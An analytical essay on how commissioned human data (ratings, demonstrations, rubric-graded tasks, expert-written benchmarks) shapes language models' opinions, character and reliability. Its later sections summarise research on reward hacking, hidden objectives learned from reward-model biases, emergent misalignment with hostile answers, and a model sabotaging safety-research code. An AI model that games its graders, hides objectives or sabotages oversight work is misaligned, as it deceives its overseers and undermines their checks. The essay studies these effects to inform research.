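In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar and colleagues used the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans to build a test of 1,498 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as science, politics and personal relationships. They compared the probability a model gave each option with the share of Americans who chose it, overall and within groups such as religious denominations or income bands. Models trained only to predict text gave answers closest to those of people with lower incomes and moderate politics, while the answers of models also trained on human feedback were closer to those of liberal, well-educated people.

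OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which was trained on human feedback, gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%. Voters in real groups disagree with each other, so the model had picked up an opinion common in some groups but lost the disagreement within them. OpenAI has since retired the model, and the figure is weak evidence about newer ones.

The raters for OpenAI's earlier InstructGPT models were mostly young and university-educated, which fits the idea that raters pass on their opinions to models. But training on human feedback also introduced OpenAI's written guidelines and a new set of demonstrations, and comparing finished models can't separate these influences.

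To study raters' opinions directly, researchers need to know who gave each rating. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes a project that recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowd workers, including samples matched to the census in the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants filled in a survey about their background and how they wanted models to behave, and the dataset links each rating to the rater's answers under a pseudonym. The project concentrated on controversial subjects and gave no guidelines on what made an answer good, so that disagreements would come from the participants themselves. Most commissioned ratings come with guidelines, which may settle a disputed case before the rater sees it. PRISM is therefore better evidence of what people prefer than of what ordinary rating projects collect.

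*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the values that Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models expressed during fine-tuning and preference training. Fine-tuning on demonstrations generally set those values, and preference training rarely changed them much. This may be because the two answers in an ordinary preference pair often differ only in quality or style, so the choice between them carries no information about values. If the result holds more widely, the people who write demonstrations influence a model's opinions more than the people who rate its answers. However, many public collections of demonstrations consist of answers by older chatbots, so the opinions a model learns from them may come from an earlier developer's choices.

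Written guidelines also seem to matter. In *Measuring political bias in Claude*, Anthropic (2025) gave models pairs of requests for the same task from opposite political sides and had a model grade how evenly they responded. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Anthropic had trained Claude to follow a written description of even-handed conduct, so such guidelines may be able to override the leanings of raters or web text. The test doesn't prove this, because Anthropic designed it, a Claude model did the grading, and nobody outside the other companies can inspect how their models were trained. It also measured whether a model treats two sides alike, while the Pew questions measured which answer it picks, so a model could do well on one test and badly on the other.

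A cleaner comparison would train several copies of the same pretrained model, changing only the raters, only the guidelines or only the demonstrations in each. Without such a comparison, nobody can quantify how much each one contributes.

### Pooling people who disagree

Even a perfectly representative group of raters doesn't produce a representative model. Suppose 60% of raters favour banning cars from a city centre and 40% oppose it. Each rater chooses the answer that matches their opinion 90% of the time. The answer in favour of the ban then wins

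0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58%

of comparisons. An ordinary reward model gives every answer one score, whoever is asking, so it learns that the answer in favour is slightly better. Reinforcement learning magnifies this small lead just as it magnifies a shared bias. With *λ*, the penalty for moving away from the starting model, at 0.1, a model that began by giving both answers equally often would end up supporting the ban 96% of the time, although 40% of the raters oppose it.

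The ratings would look the same if everyone leaned slightly towards the ban and chose that answer 58% of the time. A buyer who sees only the total can't tell mild agreement from a firm split, which is a good reason to keep profiles like PRISM's. A choice also doesn't record how much the question matters to the rater. A shopkeeper who expects the ban to close her business gets the same single vote per comparison as a rater who lives in another country.

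When raters see more than two answers, the larger group's first choice doesn't always win. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, showed that pooled preference training can act like the Borda count, a voting rule that rewards an option for each rival it beats. For example, 60% of raters might rank a full ban first, a weekend ban second and no ban last, while the other 40% rank the weekend ban first, no ban second and a full ban last. If raters compare every pair equally often and always follow their rankings, the weekend ban gets the most wins, even though 60% of raters prefer the full ban.

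| Answer | Wins against the other two | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 60% + 60% | 1.2 |
| Weekend ban | 40% + 100% | 1.4 |
| No ban | 40% + 0% | 0.4 |

The weekend ban gets the highest score even though most raters prefer a full ban. The outcome therefore depends partly on whether anyone wrote a compromise for the raters to choose.

Developers can train a separate reward model for each group, or give a smaller group more weight. Both methods require someone to decide which groups count, and one country's census isn't a sufficient basis for that decision when a product has users in many countries.

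### How people behave when they know they are training an AI

These calculations treat a rater's choices as fixed. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, tested whether people choose differently when they know that an AI will learn from them. They used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects, neither gets anything. Someone who only wanted money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers below about 30%.

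Participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. Each responded to 24 offers of between $1 and $6 out of $10, half of them apparently from an AI and half from other people. In the first experiment, 110 participants learned at the start that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session. A picture of a webcam and a line of text reminded them in every round. The other 103 heard nothing about training. The people training an AI rejected more of the offers below $4, which the researchers classed as unfair, than the other group did. Both groups rejected about as many of the fair offers.

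The hope of facing a more generous opponent later can't fully explain why people rejected more unfair offers when their choices would train an AI. A second experiment added a group whose choices would train an AI that only other people would meet. This group also rejected more unfair offers than the control group, and did not differ significantly from the group that expected to meet the AI. Treiman and colleagues point out, however, that people may have hoped others would return the favour.

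Rejecting unfair offers cost participants little. Their bonus was 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so someone who rejected all 12 unfair offers gave up an average of five cents, if every amount came up equally often. People accept more unfair offers when the stakes are higher, so the effect might shrink or disappear if rejecting them cost a day's pay.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports the same change across five experiments. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024). When participants later played again, knowing that no AI would learn from them, those who had trained an AI still rejected more unfair offers. The researchers conclude that the behaviour had become a habit, which suggests that commissioned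 work may change the worker as well as the data.

The first experiments couldn't show whether people had thought about what the AI would learn. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, changed the AI's role so that intuition and self-interest favored opposite choices. The AI would now learn to respond to offers, and some participants would later make offers to it. Someone who planned to offer $1 and keep $9 would want an AI that accepted unfair splits. Accepting unfair offers during training would teach the AI to do the same, and would also earn the participant more money immediately. Participants rejected unfair offers anyway, and Treiman and colleagues conclude that people training an AI relied more on intuition than on deliberation.

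That interpretation fits the result, but it assumes that deliberation would lead people to maximise their earnings. Someone could think carefully and still decide that an AI should refuse a bad deal.

### Ordinary values, ideals or a performance

The control groups, who accepted more unfair offers, are better evidence of people's ordinary values, meaning how they act when nothing unusual is at stake, than the rejected offers a developer might rely on. The people training an AI may have shown ideals they endorse but don't always live up to, or they may have been performing for an audience.

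The 2023 experiments can't rule out that participants were performing for an observer. Only those training an AI saw the webcam, and a picture of a camera could make anyone feel watched. Adding a group that saw the camera but knew no AI would learn from their choices would help separate the effect of feeling watched from the effect of training an AI. Participants kept up the habit after training ended, which counts somewhat against a pure performance, though they may also have wanted to stay consistent with their earlier choices. In Washington University in St. Louis' account, Wouter Kool suggests a simpler explanation, that the setting may just have brought out a natural tendency to reject offers that seem unfair, without much thought for the future.

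The distinction between what people do at work and what they write for a model also matters for demonstrations. A lawyer might advise a real client not to mention a weakness in a contract unless the other side asks, but she may recommend disclosing it when she writes an answer for a model. A developer who wants the model to be a scrupulous adviser might prefer that answer, but for predicting how negotiations go, it would make lawyers seem more forthcoming than they are.

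People also have different ideals. For example, Treiman and colleagues note that people disagree about how much waiting time, age and urgency should count when allocating donated kidneys. Some people also have hostile aims. Microsoft withdrew its Tay chatbot within 16 hours of launching it in 2016, after Twitter users deliberately taught it to write racist and antisemitic messages. Paid workers have less freedom than those users, since a reviewer may reject their work, but a worker with strong opinions can still choose which considerations to include.

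The game experiments measured what people did, but not what a trained model learned from it. They also gave participants one easily understood choice, while a worker writing contract advice makes many decisions and follows a style guide. The experiments do show that paid people can change their behavior because they know it will be used to train a model. People who wrote before anyone thought of training a model on their text could not have changed their writing for that reason.

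### A character written to order

Workers who write demonstrations usually answer as an "assistant" rather than as themselves, so somebody has to decide what kind of character the assistant is. In the essay *the void* (2025), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues that developers put too little thought into this character and left most of it undefined.

As a model learns to predict text during pretraining, it learns to infer what sort of person wrote it, because a lawyer and an angry customer would continue the same sentence differently. When developers first asked models to play a helpful AI assistant, no such assistant existed, so the models had none of its writing to learn from. In 2021, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic had a model continue 14 invented conversations in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. Those traits describe how the assistant treats a user, but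 not what it cares about or why it wants to help.

One reader of *the void* compares playing a partly specified assistant to writing dialogue for an alien species. You may know the planet's climate and some common sayings, but if another character asks about the alien's favourite video games, you have to make something up and then build on it. A model might fill such gaps from science fiction about AI. Later models can also learn from web pages about earlier chatbots, so the next model may treat a detail somebody once improvised as a fact about assistants. In the discussion of *the void*, nostalgebraist says most or all of the assistant's noticeable qualities were either choices people made early on, perhaps thoughtlessly, or a model's attempts to fill in what they left out.

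If this is right, a new model can now pick up some distortions of commissioned data from naturally occurring text, without being trained on the commissioned data itself, because people have published so many chatbot conversations and so much commentary on them.

### What early workers taught the assistant

Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset is one of the few places where outsiders can see how crowd workers shaped the early assistant role. In the helpfulness part, workers talked to a model and chose the better of two replies at each turn. In the harmlessness part, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. Anthropic mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and they tended to prefer replies that agreed with them.

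Leaving examples out of the brief avoided the repeated patterns they can cause, but it also let one label stand for many different ideas of harm. One worker might object to a rude reply and another to a polite one that explains how to pick a lock. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) audited the dataset by hand and with software, and trained models on it. It found poorly defined concepts and low-quality examples, and reported that training on the data could make a model's safety behaviour differ between demographic groups. For instance, a model could learn to refuse an innocent question about a minority if that minority appeared mainly in hostile messages.

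The audit supports the claim that the early role was poorly defined. It does not establish whether this explains the odd behaviour of later assistants, because developers have changed their data and methods many times since.

### Objections to the thin role

Later training may overwhelm whatever a model learned about assistants from web text. In a comment on *the void*, evhub describes a toy model with one good character and one bad one. Writing about dangerous AI might shift the balance between them by "a couple bits" (two bits is a factor of four), but later training applies pressure many orders of magnitude greater. For example, if web text makes the bad character four times as likely as the good one, and later training favours the good one by a million to one, the good one ends up 250,000 times as likely as the bad one.

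The reply is that later training can only separate characters that behave differently during it. If two characters would answer every training question the same way, more examples won't change how likely the model is to have one rather than the other. For example, one might be honest because it values honesty, and the other because it expects someone to check. They would behave differently only in situations the training left out, and which one users met there would depend on how likely each was before that training. How much this matters depends on how many such situations remain, which neither side has measured.

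Richard Ngo objects that people also start out with thin identities. A child may want to be polite before knowing what politeness involves, and work out the details over time. On this view, an incomplete description is a normal starting point, although a model could still fill it in badly.

Developers also now write fuller descriptions of the character they want a model to have. Anthropic has published a document it calls Claude's constitution and confirmed that it uses it in training. According to Willison, the document has over 35,000 tokens, and two of the 15 outside contributors it acknowledges are Catholic clergy. A long description leaves less for workers to guess or for a model to improvise. It also concentrates influence, since a few authors and reviewers can affect the character more than thousands of raters. nostalgebraist wants developers to go further and describe a whole person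 whose helpfulness follows from the rest of their character, instead of training for helpfulness separately.

Commenters on *the void* propose testing the main claim by training a model to answer consistently with everything that one well-documented person, such as Abraham Lincoln, wrote, and comparing it with an ordinary assistant. If the Lincoln model behaved more consistently in unfamiliar situations, that would suggest that ordinary assistants are inconsistent partly because their role is thinly defined. nostalgebraist once fine-tuned a bot on posts from a personal blog, but the models available at the time were too weak to settle the question.

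### Predicting people without sharing their values

Training a model to predict human writing may not give it human values. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that learning to predict text is a different task from being like the people who wrote it. To predict a landlord's letter and the tenant's reply, a model has to represent what each of them wants, but it doesn't have to share either person's goals.

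Commissioned and naturally occurring text both contain kindness, cruelty and indifference, and a model that predicts such text well can produce any of them. *LLMs roleplay characters* summarises an idea called the persona selection model, which treats later training as selecting one character from the many learned in pretraining. On this view, human writing supplies the decent characters, but the developer still has to select one.

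The disagreement is over what happens after training selects a character. If training ties the model firmly to that character, it may not matter much in practice whether the model "really" has the character's values. If the model adopts the character only when a prompt resembles its training, a different prompt may bring out another character. Reinforcement learning complicates both views, because long training on scores may create behaviour that no human writer displayed. Replacing hurried workers with diarists and letter-writers could improve the range of characters a model can adopt, but wouldn't determine which one it adopts with a user.

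### Satisfying whoever checks the work

A worker on a strict project learns what reviewers accept. The hypothesis is that a model can learn a similar but more general habit of working out what will pass review and supplying it, whatever the task. This would go beyond sycophancy towards a user, because the work might have to satisfy a rubric, a set of software tests or a reviewer the user never sees.

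When checks are accurate, doing the job properly and satisfying the checker earn the same score. Let *ε* be the share of items on which the checker rejects proper work and accepts something else. A model that always works properly then scores 1 − *ε* on average, and one that always satisfies the checker scores 1. If these were the only two habits available, training with penalty *λ* would multiply the odds of the checker-satisfying habit by

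e^(*ε*/*λ*)

With *λ* at 0.1, an error rate of 2% multiplies the odds by 1.2, and an error rate of 30% multiplies them by 20. The calculation assumes the model learns one habit and applies it to every task. It may instead learn separate tricks, such as writing longer answers for one grader and adding headings for another, and these might not form a general aim.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, showed that a model can learn a general habit from training. They trained a model on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a tendency to give recipes higher scores if they include chocolate. They then trained it to act on most of these biases, and it also exploited some it had only read about. Patterns of internal activity linked to the biases appeared even at the markers that separate the assistant's turns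 from the user's, so the habit seems to have become part of how the model represented the assistant. But the researchers designed both the documents and the training to produce this result.

Evidence from ordinary models is less direct. In the comments on *the void*, nostalgebraist points to studies in which models agreed too readily with users even before reinforcement learning, which often made the problem little worse. Ryan Greenblatt replies that some later training, particularly on users' approval, probably made it much worse. If this tendency can come from pretraining, a model's willingness to please doesn't prove that its checkers taught it to.

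### When narrow training changes conduct broadly

Other experiments show that training on one kind of bad behaviour can affect unrelated behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers with undisclosed security flaws. When asked a selected set of questions about other subjects, the model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave people. Nature published a version of the work in 2026.

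In the same study, when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code to use in a computer security class, the code was just as flawed but the model did not become hostile. This suggests that the hostile model learned less from the flaws themselves than from what hiding them from a user implied about the coder's character.

Rewarded cheating can have similar effects. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a pretrained model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks where the cheats worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other tests, and tried to sabotage code for safety research in 12% of trials. Further training on chat prompts improved its conduct in conversations, but problems remained in longer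 tasks that required it to act on its own.

Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable removed most of the wider misbehaviour, although the model still cheated. Sam Marks had suggested a similar approach a few months earlier in the discussion of *the void*. He argued that developers will sometimes reward bad behaviour by accident because they can't check everything, and that a model might develop a better character if it believed the behaviour was allowed.

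The experiments don't show that training on rushed contract answers makes a model dishonest in general. Every programming answer hid a danger, whereas a contract answer written in 20 minutes that misses the liability cap is usually an honest attempt. If a model infers anything about the writer from such an answer, it might infer haste or a strict template rather than malice. The cheating experiment used tasks chosen because they were easy to exploit, and the model had been given information about the exploits beforehand.

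OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that models misbehaved broadly after fine-tuning on deliberately incorrect advice in narrow fields. In the same study, a few hundred harmless examples reversed the effect. Ordinary commissioned data mixes good and bad answers from the start, which should make a broad change less likely. A project in which most workers submit confident answers they haven't checked would be closer to the experiment.

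A direct test would train three copies of one model on answers to the same contract questions. One copy would learn from answers that workers wrote in 20 minutes, another from answers the same people wrote with a full day, and the third from hurried answers that the prompts describe as quick first impressions. Researchers would then give all three copies unrelated tasks with a check that is easy to fool. If only the copy trained on unlabelled hurried answers cheated more often, that would be good evidence that ordinary short sessions can damage a model's character.

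## Expert pay, longer tasks and recorded work as remedies

Many developers already hire lawyers and engineers, allow hours or days for an item rather than 20 minutes, and often buy tasks with rubrics instead of buying demonstrations. Each change fixes only some of the distortions.

| Change | What improves | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists replace crowd workers | Knowledge of the subject | Style guides, habits common to a profession, no real client |
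| Hours replace minutes | Time to read, look things up and revise | Pay for whatever the buyer can count, documents the worker never receives |
| Tasks with rubrics replace demonstrations | The model no longer copies a worker's phrases | Anything the rubric omits, and the grader's tastes |

Specialists may also work under conditions much like those of crowd workers. Longreads, summarising an investigation by The Verge, describes precarious jobs in which professionals' earnings depend on productivity measures that vary between platforms and seem mysterious to workers. A lawyer who suspects that the platform rewards speed has a reason to stop early, even if the hourly rate is high.

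### How a supplier makes one task

Mechanize, a company that sells reinforcement learning tasks and environments to AI developers, has described how its engineers make software tasks. A lawyer could make a task about the contract clause in a similar way.

She starts with a scenario that current models handle badly. A small software firm has to decide by Friday whether to sign a contract with its largest customer, and its founder asks for advice on the clause promising to cover all losses. The materials are the 30-page contract, a summary of the firm's insurance and an email from the founder, who mentions that the firm has three weeks of cash left and that the customer will pay 40% of the price on signing.

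The lawyer then writes a rubric with five items.

| The response… | Points |
|---|---|
| explains that the clause covers all losses "in connection with the services" | 2 |
| says that the liability cap does not apply to this clause | 3 |
| compares the possible losses with the firm's insurance | 2 |
| proposes replacement wording | 2 |
| cites no invented statute or court decision | 1 |

Next, several models attempt the task many times in trial runs, and the lawyer reads the attempts to find out whether low scores reflect the models' weaknesses or her own mistakes. In a software example from Mechanize, a model was instructed to put its finished work on the project's main branch. The model made its own copy of the project and put the work on that copy's main branch, but the grader checked only the original, so the model scored zero. A legal grader could make a similar mistake if it searched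 for the words "liability cap" and the response used "limit on damages" instead.

The trial runs also measure difficulty. People in the industry told Epoch AI that they wanted models to succeed in at least 2% or 3% of attempts, or at least once in 64 or 128. If no attempt succeeds, the task may be impossible, unless another person has solved it without seeing the answer. At a 2% success rate, there is a 73% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. Once models succeed about 70% of the time, a developer might replace the task with harder ones.

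A colleague then reviews the task. At Mechanize, a typical task takes about a week, and most of the effort goes into making the grader fair and consistent. Mechanize combines software tests with a rubric that a language model applies. Tests are reliable but require overly detailed instructions, while a model's grading is more flexible but can vary between runs.

Finally, the developer uses the task in reinforcement learning. A common method compares several attempts at the same task. Leaving out a scaling factor, the training signal for attempt *i* is

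*A*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − average of all the *r*'s

where *r*ᵢ is the attempt's score. Training makes attempts with a positive *A*ᵢ more likely and those with a negative *A*ᵢ less likely.

### How bad advice gets full marks

Suppose a response explains the clause, points out the missing cap, compares the risk with the insurance and drafts better wording, without inventing any law. It also advises the firm not to sign until the customer accepts the new wording. The response scores 10 out of 10, but when the founder follows the advice, the customer's lawyers take a month to reply and the firm runs out of money.

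Another response covers the first three points but advises the firm to accept the clause in return for earlier payment dates. Accepting the clause requires no replacement wording, so the response offers none and scores 8. If a batch contains two responses of each kind, the average is 9, so the training signal is +1 for the harmful advice and −1 for the useful advice. The task then teaches the model to give the wrong advice, even if the specialist spent a week on it. If all the responses score 10, the signal is zero, and the task can't teach the model to take the founder's email into account.

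The lawyer could add a sixth item about the firm's cash, but only if she notices that it is missing. She could also ask the grader whether the response would serve the client well, but that would bring back the problems of an overall rating. A long list of criteria can also become a template for responses, because the model learns to mention everything that might earn a point.

Models also find ways to score well without doing the task, which is known as reward hacking. The people who spoke to Epoch AI consistently named it as a top concern. In one example, a model asked to fix a program looks up a later version of the code that already contains the fix. One founder said it took many rounds of changes to make a grader resistant to such tricks.

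A faulty rubric can also affect fine-tuning, because some developers use successful attempts as demonstrations. They would then train the model to imitate the response that told the firm not to sign. Suppliers can sell the same task to several developers, and exclusive rights cost roughly four or five times as much, so one mistake may affect more than one company's models.

Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, according to Epoch AI's interviews. At an illustrative $100 an hour, even $2,000 pays for only 20 hours, about half of the week that Mechanize describes. Cheap tasks may be a false economy, because Mechanize estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing for each task during training. The cost of a usable task is then

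(price + $2,400) / (1 − share of faulty tasks)

If each task has $2,400 in costs beyond its price and 40% of $500 tasks are faulty, each usable one costs $4,833. If only 10% of $1,500 tasks are faulty, each usable one costs $4,333. This calculation assumes that a faulty task is merely useless, although it could also make the model worse.

### The argument for full-time specialists

In *Sweatshop data is over* (July 2025), Mechanize's founders, Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil, say that repetitive labelling by contractors, often for a few dollars an hour, was enough to make early models useful. In their view, models have now mastered the basics but struggle with long, complicated work such as managing a large software project. They think teaching these abilities requires specialists who work on training environments full-time for months, because skilled contractors who work only occasionally lack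 sustained context.

Besiroglu and colleagues give the example of an engineer who runs a company's computer systems. A test in controlled conditions may check only that a system works, but a good engineer also builds it to keep working when a part fails or traffic suddenly grows. They say coding tools trained mainly on simple tests often fall short of this standard.

They also compare two older AI systems, AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3. AlphaGo Zero used more computing power in training but could only play Go, while GPT-3 could write essays and translate languages because it had learned from ordinary text. This supports their claim that the choice of training data matters, but it is weaker support for hiring full-time specialists, because nobody had commissioned the text GPT-3 learned from.

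Mechanize sells the training environments that the essay recommends, and the essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. The essay contains no experiment comparing data from full-time staff with data from contractors. Some evidence does point in the same direction as the essay. METR's contractors needed over an hour to get used to unfamiliar code, and the workers in the video caption project usually needed months of training.

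Perrigo wrote his TIME article in reply to this essay. He argued that low-paid data work was not over, pointing out that Meta and TikTok still relied on thousands of contractors to remove harmful content. Milagros Miceli told him that many data workers now check whether AI models work as planned, and that these are often the same people who used to moderate content or label data.

Both sides could be right, since the essay is mainly about where new abilities will come from and the reply is about who still does the work. But if low-paid workers check the output of models that specialists helped to train, hurried work can cause the same problems at the checking stage.

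Full-time employment doesn't remove the incentive to favour volume either. Mechanize tells prospective engineers that its expectations are mostly about how many tasks they ship per month. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, such a target encourages engineers to neglect whatever reviewers can't easily see. Reviews, steady jobs and a reputation with colleagues all discourage that neglect, and the company says a 40-hour week is enough to meet its expectations. Its engineers also spend most of their time directing AI coding agents and write little code themselves, so existing models influence even these tasks.

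Google seems to have found Mechanize's expertise valuable. Dina reported in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (2026) that Google was discussing a deal worth more than $1.5 billion for the startup, which had about 35 people. In September 2026, Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026) ("Google completes its talent acquisition of the startup Mechanize to strengthen its AI coding") cited a Business Insider report that Google had completed a deal to hire Mechanize's staff. A high price shows what a buyer expects from a team, but it is weak evidence of how well models learn from the team's tasks.

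### Errors in questions written by experts

Audits of difficult test sets give a better idea of how reliable expert-written items are. Developers use these sets to measure models rather than train them, so the audits show the quality of data a collection method produces, but not how training on that data would affect a model.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) describes a set of 2,500 questions from experts in dozens of subjects. The organisers offered prizes for good questions, but accepted only those that leading models got wrong. As with other adversarially collected data, questions with a wrong official answer were especially likely to pass this filter. According to Ríos (2025), reviewers were told to spend no more than five minutes checking each explanation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that they did not have to fully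 verify its accuracy.

FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI tools for scientific research, used its own literature-search agent and human experts to check 321 of the exam's chemistry and biology questions. Published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the rest depended on interpretation. The exam's makers later did their own check and found an error rate of 18%. Even 18% is high for a test on which people pay attention to small differences between models.

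*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked the whole exam, accepting 668 questions unchanged, repairing 1,143 and leaving 689 unsettled. The repaired and unsettled questions make up nearly three quarters of the exam, but not all of them had wrong answers. Some of the repaired questions had faults only in the explanation, and many of the unsettled ones needed expertise that the reviewers lacked.

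One question asked how often a language model would accept text suggested by an identical model. The official answer was less than 100%, because computer chips can round numbers slightly differently. The reviewers changed it to exactly 100%, the theoretical rate. The original writer was right about the hardware, but that detail didn't answer the question.

Most of the questions that did not pass the first check had sound problem statements, but more of their explanations were invalid than valid. A correct final answer can come with a faulty explanation, which matters to anyone buying reasoning traces. When Zhai and colleagues changed the wording or answer of some questions, GPT-5.2's accuracy on those questions rose from 14% to 52%. They had used models to flag suspicious questions and suggest repairs, so the new answers may be biased towards those that models tend to give.

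Low pay and short sessions are less likely to explain the errors in FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems that experts wrote and vetted. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The June revision addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, which implies a total of about 350. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

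Longer tasks also give experts more chances to make a mistake. If a solution has 20 steps and each has a 2.5% chance of an error that nobody catches, about 40% of solutions will contain at least one. Buyers who replace ten-minute questions with day-long problems therefore need to spend more on checking too, and few people may be qualified to do it.

### Real software problems with unsuitable tests

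SWE-bench Verified takes its problems from real issues in open-source software, together with the repairs that programmers made and the tests that came with those repairs. In 2024, OpenAI hired software engineers to screen 1,699 problems. Three engineers reviewed each one, and 500 made it into the final set.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems. These make up 16% of the full set of 500, but the audit didn't cover the other 362, and problems that a model often fails are more likely to be flawed.

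In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test required a function called "get_annotation", although the problem description never mentioned that name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't include. For example, a programmer had fixed three faults at once, and the tests covered all three, but the description mentioned only one.

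These tests suited the original programmers, who were checking their own repairs and knew what they had changed. The tests became unfair when somebody reused them to judge someone who had only the description. Recorded work can therefore lose its context just as a commissioned task can, and three paid reviewers per problem still missed many such cases.

Another disadvantage of public material is that models may have seen it before. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning included a parameter that the tests required but the description omitted, and placed it in roughly the right version of the software. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. According to NeuronFeed, OpenAI later found breaking flaws in about 30% of its 731 public tasks too.

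The error rates of these sets don't show whether natural or commissioned problems are better, because each audit chose its items differently and counted different faults. The errors' likely effect on training is also uncertain. A test that requires a function name the problem doesn't mention could reward a model for memorising the original code. But if no attempt ever passed, the training signal would be zero and the task would only waste computing time.

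### Closer to real work

Developers could instead collect more of the work people do in their ordinary jobs. The table compares four ways to do this, along with synthetic data (text written by a model).

| Source | What it restores | What it still omits | Privacy and ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks built from real work products | Realistic documents and professional standards | The client's follow-up questions and the consequences of the advice | An employer or client may own the originals |
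| Past work supplied by contractors | Choices made for a real reader | Phone calls, rejected drafts and unwritten reasons | The contractor may have no right to share it |
| Recordings of people at work | The order of steps, false starts and corrections | Unspoken thoughts, and the habits people change when watched | Screens show colleagues' messages and clients' secrets |
| User logs with consent | Vague requests and real follow-up questions | Reliable answers, and questions people never ask a chatbot | The user's consent doesn't cover other people in the text |
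| Synthetic data with a small human share | Volume, at low cost | Anything that both the model and the few human examples lack | The text may repeat private material the model has learned |

For GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, experienced professionals in 44 occupations created tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a legal brief or an engineering plan. Other professionals then compared the models' work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. OpenAI says that writing the tasks privately makes models less likely to have seen them but takes a lot of resources. GDPval is a test set, so it doesn't show whether training on realistic tasks works better than training on invented ones. Its tasks also supply the relevant documents at the start, whereas a real client may forget to send one.

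Collecting past work goes further, because nobody produced that work for an AI. Wired reported in January 2026 that OpenAI was asking contractors to upload real work from current or former jobs after removing confidential information. The lawyer would have to remove the client's name, the price and perhaps the insurance details from the letter. If the letter recommends a concession because the client is short of cash, removing that fact makes good advice look arbitrary. Contractors also choose what to upload, and few will include work that shows their mistakes.

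Recordings can capture mistakes and the steps that corrected them. In *Video PreTraining* (2022), OpenAI researchers recorded contractors' screens and key presses during about 2,000 hours of the video game Minecraft. They used the recordings to train a model to work out which keys a player had pressed. They then used it to label about 70,000 hours of gameplay video from the web, which made that video usable for training. Lawyers' work on contracts is harder to learn this way, because few lawyers publish videos of their screens and much of the work happens between key presses. People who know that an AI will learn from a recording may also behave differently, as Treiman and colleagues' participants did.

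Companies that already have a popular product can collect user logs most easily. Epoch AI mentions that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, can build training tasks from its users' data. For *WildChat* (2024), researchers gave people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish their conversations, and collected about a million. The reward was for sharing their requests, so users still had reasons to ask about their own problems. Because ChatGPT wrote all the answers, a fair comparison with commissioned prompts would have to use the same source of answers for both.

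The clearest direct comparisons are with synthetic data. In *A Little Human Data Goes a Long Way* (2024), Ashok and May gradually replaced human-written training examples with synthetic ones in eight fact-checking and question-answering datasets. Replacing up to 90% of the examples reduced performance only slightly, but replacing the last 10% reduced it sharply. Adding as few as 125 human examples reliably improved models trained only on synthetic data.

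This suggests a buyer could spend the same budget on fewer, better human examples. With $50,000, it could buy 125 careful answers at $400 each instead of 2,000 hurried ones at $25 each, and fill out the dataset with synthetic text. But the human examples in the study were ordinary dataset items, and the tasks had short, checkable answers. The result may not hold for contract advice. A small human share also gives each writer's habits more weight.

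### An experiment to separate the causes

None of these comparisons shows whether pay, time or instructions harm commissioned data most, because real projects usually change several of them at once. An experiment could vary each one separately and spend the same amount on every dataset. The version below spends $60,000 on each dataset and uses the same kinds of question about contracts.

| Dataset | Hourly pay | Time per answer | Instructions | Answers |
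|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | $50 | 30 minutes | Detailed style guide | 2,400 |
| Higher pay | $100 | 30 minutes | Detailed style guide | 1,200 |
| More time | $50 | 4 hours | Detailed style guide | 300 |
| Freer instructions | $50 | 30 minutes | Purpose and reader only | 2,400 |

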